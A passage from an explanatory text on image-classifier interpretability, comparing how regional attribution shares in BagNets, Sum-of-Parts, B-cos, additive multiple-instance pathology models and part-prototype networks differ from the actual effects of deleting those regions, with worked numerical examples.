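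Testing this on the boat takes four images. In all four, $M$ is the set of pixels the boat occupies in the original photograph. Suppose the mean probability of "boat" is 0.9 for a boat on water, 0.6 for the same boat on a lawn, 0.3 for a floating log and 0.05 for the log on a lawn. Replacing the lawn with water raises the score by 0.3 when the boat is present and by 0.25 when the log is there instead. Replacing the log with the boat raises it by 0.6 on water and by 0.55 on the lawn. For this network, the boat matters about twice as much as the water, but an attribution map that covered only the boat would omit the water, which is also a cause of the label.

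## Models whose regional contributions can be read off

Measuring how much the boat and the water each contributed took four test images and four runs of the network. Some researchers instead build networks that compute a term for each region and combine the terms into the score in a known way, so a single run gives every region's contribution. Whether a contribution also predicts the effect of removing the region depends on whether its term uses only the pixels in that region.

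### Scoring small patches separately

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, designed BagNets, a variant of the ResNet-50 network that scores small patches one by one. They replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which keeps the receptive field of the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A linear classifier computes the evidence $e_c(x_j)$ for class $c$ in each patch $x_j$, and the class logit is the average over all $n$ patches:

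$$f_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_c(x_j).$$

Take a photograph with four patches that do not overlap, and suppose that a plain grey patch has an evidence of 2 for "husky":

| Patch | Evidence for "husky" | Share of the logit | Deletion effect with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ears | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lead | −4 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The shares add up to the logit of 2, and the face's share stays at 2 whatever the other patches show. A patch's share differs from its deletion effect because the grey patch that replaces it has evidence of its own. Greying the grass, whose share is zero, raises the logit by 0.5. Once the analyst knows the evidence for grey, they can use the table to calculate the deletion effect of any set of patches. Because patches cannot interact, the effect of deleting the face and ears together is the sum of their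 separate effects, $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$.

BagNet patches overlap, so a patch on the edge of a region contains pixels from both sides. As Brendel and Bethge point out, the effects of several changes are therefore guaranteed to add up only if the changes are more than one patch width apart. Pixels within a patch can still interact in any way. The guarantee also covers only the logit, because the softmax depends on the scores of the other classes too.

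Within these limits, the patch evidence directly records how the network reached its answer. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. In one photograph, a network mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the strongest evidence came from the edges of green cucumber slices.

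The network cannot use the arrangement of the patches, however. A picture of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

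Brendel and Bethge also tested how closely ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They replaced about a quarter of an image's patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks had more. Adding up the separate effects of distant regions therefore approximates their joint effect better for VGG-16 than for those deeper networks.

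### Groups of patches and the error of single credits

A fixed grid can put a dog's ears and muzzle in different patches, which a BagNet then has to score separately. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, let the model choose its own groups of patches for each image. They start from a trained network $h$ and leave its weights unchanged. A new component selects up to 20 groups, each covering 20% of the image, and $h$ scores each group with everything else masked. A second component gives each group a weight $c_i$, often zero, and the final logit is

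$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x)\, h\big(g_i(x) \odot x\big),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the mask for group $i$.

You and colleagues justify the use of groups with a theorem about how well credits can predict interventions. The *deletion error* for a set of features $S$ is the absolute difference between the true effect of deleting $S$ and the total credit of all groups that $S$ touches. The *insertion error* is the same for inserting $S$, but counts only the groups that lie entirely inside $S$. The total error is the sum over all possible sets. The results are:

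1. If the target function is a product of $d$ on-or-off features, no assignment of one credit to each feature can bring the total deletion error below a certain bound.
2. The same is true of the total insertion error if the function is the sum of two products, each using two thirds of the features and sharing one third.
3. For any polynomial with $m$ terms, $m$ groups are enough to make both errors zero.

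The AND model shows why single credits fail. Deleting the left region, the right region or both lowers the score by 1, so the credits would need to satisfy $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$. No pair of numbers satisfies all three, and the smallest possible total error is 1. A single group containing both regions, with a credit of 1, predicts all three effects correctly. For the toy X-ray, the groups $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$, $\{A,B\}$ and $\{C\}$, with credits 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, also predict every effect correctly. For example, deleting $A$ affects $\{A\}$ and $\{A,B\}$, whose credits sum to the correct 0.5.

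You et al. calculated the bounds for increasing numbers of features and found that they grow exponentially. Part of this growth comes from adding up errors over all subsets, whose number doubles with each added feature. For a product of 100 features, giving each one a credit of 0.02 results in an average deletion error of only about 0.08 per subset. The error is much larger for a single feature, because deleting any one of them lowers the score by 1, while its credit predicts a drop of 0.02.

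The theorem concerns how well credits predict interventions, not how accurately a model classifies complete inputs. In the AND model, two credits of 0.5 add up to the right score for the full image. You et al. conclude that models with one term per feature "cannot model even simple polynomials". This is true if each term depends only on its own feature, but their definition also allows weights that depend on the whole input, and such weights can produce any score. The third result shows that suitable groups exist, but not that training will find them.

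In a Sum-of-Parts model, $c_i\,h(g_i \odot x)$ is exactly group $i$'s share of the logit, but it may not equal the group's deletion effect, because the model computes the masks from the whole image and each group's weight depends on the other groups. Suppose two groups have logits of 6 and 2 and weights of 0.5 each, so they contribute 3 and 1 to a total of 4. If hiding the first group shifts all the weight to the second, the total falls to 2, so the first group's deletion effect is 2, although its share is 3. The share also applies only to the group as a whole, since $h$ can combine the patches inside it in any way.

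The masks themselves could also reveal the class, as a bird-shaped mask would. You et al. tested this by training another network to guess the class from the masks alone. It was right 0.10% of the time with Sum-of-Parts masks, no better than chance, but 13.40% with masks from one of the attribution methods they compared. This is good evidence that the shapes of the Sum-of-Parts masks revealed little about the class. Hidden pixels may still have had an influence, because the model may have used them to decide which patches to show.

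On ImageNet-S, an image collection with annotated objects, the Sum-of-Parts model had an error rate of 26.7%, against 9.7% for the vision transformer it was built from. BagNet's error rate was 50.1%, though it uses a different, older kind of network. The mean squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.025 on a cosmology task that involves predicting properties of the universe from maps of matter. The model runs $h$ once per group, but accuracy on ImageNet-S levelled off at five groups.

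### An exact sum whose weights depend on the input

B-cos networks process the whole image at once and get an exact sum by changing the network's units. An ordinary unit with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. *COMIX* (2025), a paper on explaining images with prototypes, gives the B-cos version, which is equivalent to

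$$\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\operatorname{sign}(\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|^{B-1}\,(w \cdot x).$$

If $B$ is greater than 1, the output is small unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, which encourages the weights to align with important patterns during training. For any given input, the unit multiplies $x$ by a fixed set of weights. A stack of such layers therefore collapses into a single linear map,

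$$f(x) = W(x)\,x = \sum_i W_i(x)\,x_i,$$

and $W_i(x)\,x_i$ is position $i$'s exact share of the score.

A ReLU network without bias terms also has this property. Its gradient serves as $W(x)$, so input times gradient sums exactly to the output. B-cos networks differ in their weights. In tests on CIFAR-10, *B-cos Networks* (2022) found that these aligned much more closely with the input when $B$ was 2.5 than when it was 1.

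The shares are still not deletion effects, because changing any pixel can change $W(x)$ for all of them. Take one unit with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(3, 4)$. The input has length 5 and $\cos\theta = 0.6$, so the output is $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$:

| Pixel | Share of the output | Output without it | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | −1.2 |

The second pixel has no share of the score, so a map of this unit would show it as irrelevant. Yet setting that pixel to zero raises the output to 3, because the remaining input lines up perfectly with the weights. The map correctly divides the score at this input but does not describe what happens at another.

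The accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of an ordinary one is measured on complete images, and it can vary with $B$. You et al. report a 95.4% error for B-cos on ImageNet-S, but this is not a measure of that loss because they masked all but the fifth of each image with the most B-cos credit. The high error may mean that the credit poorly identified the regions the network relies on, or that the network classifies heavily masked images poorly.

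### One label for thousands of patches

Pathologists diagnose many diseases from thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A digital slide can contain billions of pixels but usually has only one label, such as "cancer". In *multiple-instance learning* (MIL), the software cuts the slide into patches, treats them as an unordered bag and learns from the label of the whole bag. The slides in *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) yielded an average of about 10,000 patches each.

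In the standard attention model, a network turns each patch into a feature vector $v_i$ and gives it an attention weight $\alpha_i$. The weights are positive and sum to 1. A second network $\psi$ then computes the score from the weighted sum:

$$f = \psi\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i v_i\Big).$$

Researchers commonly display the weights as a heatmap. As late as March 2026, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues) stated that the validity of heatmaps for such models had "barely been investigated".

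Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Additive MIL* why attention weights are not contributions. A patch with a positive weight may be evidence for cancer or against it. Healthy tissue that resembles a tumour, for example, may get a high weight because it helps the model rule cancer out. A weight also does not show which class a patch supports, and $\psi$ can combine patches in ways the weights do not reflect. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) adds that patches with low weights can contribute substantially.

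Javed and colleagues' solution is to apply $\psi$ to each patch before adding:

$$f = \sum_i \psi(\alpha_i v_i).$$

Each term is then the patch's exact share of the logit, with a sign and a separate value for each class. These shares have been proved to be proportional to Shapley values. But the attention weights come from a softmax over all patches, so the result applies to removing patches only if the remaining patches keep their original weights.

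For example, a slide might have one tumour patch, where $v = 4$, and one healthy patch, where $v = 0$. If each has an attention weight of 0.5 and $\psi$ leaves its input unchanged, their shares are 2 and 0. If someone removes the healthy patch and reruns the model, the tumour patch gets all the attention and the score rises from 2 to 4. The healthy patch therefore has a share of 0 but a deletion effect of −2. If the model recalculates attention for every subset of patches and an empty slide scores 0, the Shapley values are 3 for the tumour patch and −1 for the healthy patch.

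The guarantee is even weaker in the additive version of TransMIL, a transformer for slides. Patches exchange information before the model computes a separate term for each one, so a patch's share of the score may come from evidence elsewhere in the tissue, just as the sky's token got credit that came from the aeroplane.

Making the attention model additive did not reduce performance much in Javed and colleagues' tests. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guessing, rose from 0.750 to 0.846 for detecting breast cancer spread to lymph nodes (the Camelyon16 dataset) and fell slightly, from 0.946 to 0.941, for distinguishing two types of lung cancer. They did not report how much results varied between training runs. Hense and colleagues reached 0.93 on Camelyon16 with an ordinary attention model that used features from a network pretrained on tissue images,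 so Javed and colleagues' large improvement on that dataset may partly reflect a weak baseline.

Javed and colleagues also compared the additive and attention heatmaps of the same model with a pathologist's outlines of the tumours. The additive heatmap localised the tumours modestly better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.42 compared with 0.36 for attention, but this comparison does not test faithfulness.

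Hense and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage for the additive model on artificial tasks that depend on combinations of handwritten digits. In one task, a bag of digit images was positive if it contained two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4, so a 3 mattered only together with a 2 or a 4. The additive model's area under the ROC curve was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the attention model and 0.92 for TransMIL. In another task, the models had to compare how many different positive and negative numbers were in the bag, and the areas were 0.89, 0.97 and 0.98 respectively. An additive model may have a similar disadvantage if a diagnosis depends on the combination of a tumour and the tissue around it.

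Their own method, xMIL-LRP, leaves the model as it is and explains it afterwards with layer-wise relevance propagation. To test it on real slides, they computed deletion curves by dropping patches from the bag, which needs no grey filling because a bag can have any number of patches. The average areas under the curve for TransMIL, where lower is better, were:

| Order of removal | Tumour detection | Lung cancer type | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
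|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Score of each patch alone | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| xMIL-LRP | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

xMIL-LRP also came first on all four tasks with the attention model. The averages hide large differences between slides, with standard deviations of up to 0.30 for xMIL-LRP and 0.45 for attention on TransMIL. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention was not faithful outside simple tumour detection. That fits the HPV column, where attention barely beat random removal, but seems too strong for TP53, where it scored 0.64 against 0.94.

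They left the additive model out of this test because its explanations are "faithful by design". Its shares are faithful at the original input, but removing patches changes the attention given to the remaining ones, as in the tumour example. The test could therefore have shown how well the shares predict the effect of removing patches.

Scoring each patch alone can also mislead. On one slide, TransMIL's score for HPV infection was close to 0, but every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 by itself. The patch scores measure how the model responds to a slide with only one patch, so we can learn little from them about the full slide.

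*Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, which modifies tissue patches and reruns the model. The paper found that attention maps often highlight regions that do not directly influence the prediction, and that models for detecting breast cancer spread may overlook small tumours. *ReaMIL* (2026) measures how quickly a model's confidence rises as diagnostic patches are added, and how few are enough for a diagnosis. This tests sufficiency, so the slide may contain other small sets of patches that would also be enough.

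*Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a model's behaviour matches readable decision rules, to separate cases like the AND and OR models. Such rules could distinguish "tumour and inflammation" from "tumour or inflammation".

With a heatmap, the pathologist must also work out what the highlighted tissue has in common. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features, to learn tissue concepts automatically. The model predicts from those concepts, and users can intervene on one to see how the prediction changes. However, this shows the effect of a kind of tissue rather than of a particular place on the slide.

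### When the displayed patch is not the source

Part-prototype networks try to show both what the evidence is and where it lies. They learn a set of typical parts, such as a red beak, and compare them with each location in an image's feature map. In a common version, the class logit is a weighted sum of the best match for each prototype:

$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x).$$

If the beak prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, it contributes exactly 1.8 to the logit. The software draws a box around the best match in the image, and the reader concludes that the pixels inside it contributed 1.8.

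Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, show why this can be wrong. The network computes the similarities in its penultimate layer, where a location's receptive field often extends beyond the displayed region. They call this mismatch *spatial explanation misalignment*. In the beak example, suppose the pixels in the box contribute 0.2 to the similarity and the surrounding feathers contribute 0.7. Covering the beak then lowers the logit by 0.4, while covering the feathers lowers it by 1.4. The prototype's contribution is still exactly 1.8, but 1.4 of it comes from outside the box.

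Sacha and colleagues developed a benchmark that measures this misalignment in several ways, and a method to compensate for it, which they applied to existing prototype networks. A user can also check a single explanation by altering only the pixels outside the box. If the similarity changes a lot, the box does not contain all the evidence. The claim about the box is much better supported if the similarity stays the same under many different alterations.

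Even then, a viewer may misunderstand what the prototype and the image have in common. Brendel and Bethge note that two images can be close in a network's internal representation without sharing any feature a person would recognise. The box may contain the right pixels, but the network may be responding to their texture while the viewer sees a beak. An analyst could test this by changing the beak's texture but not its shape, then its shape but not its texture, and comparing the two similarity scores.
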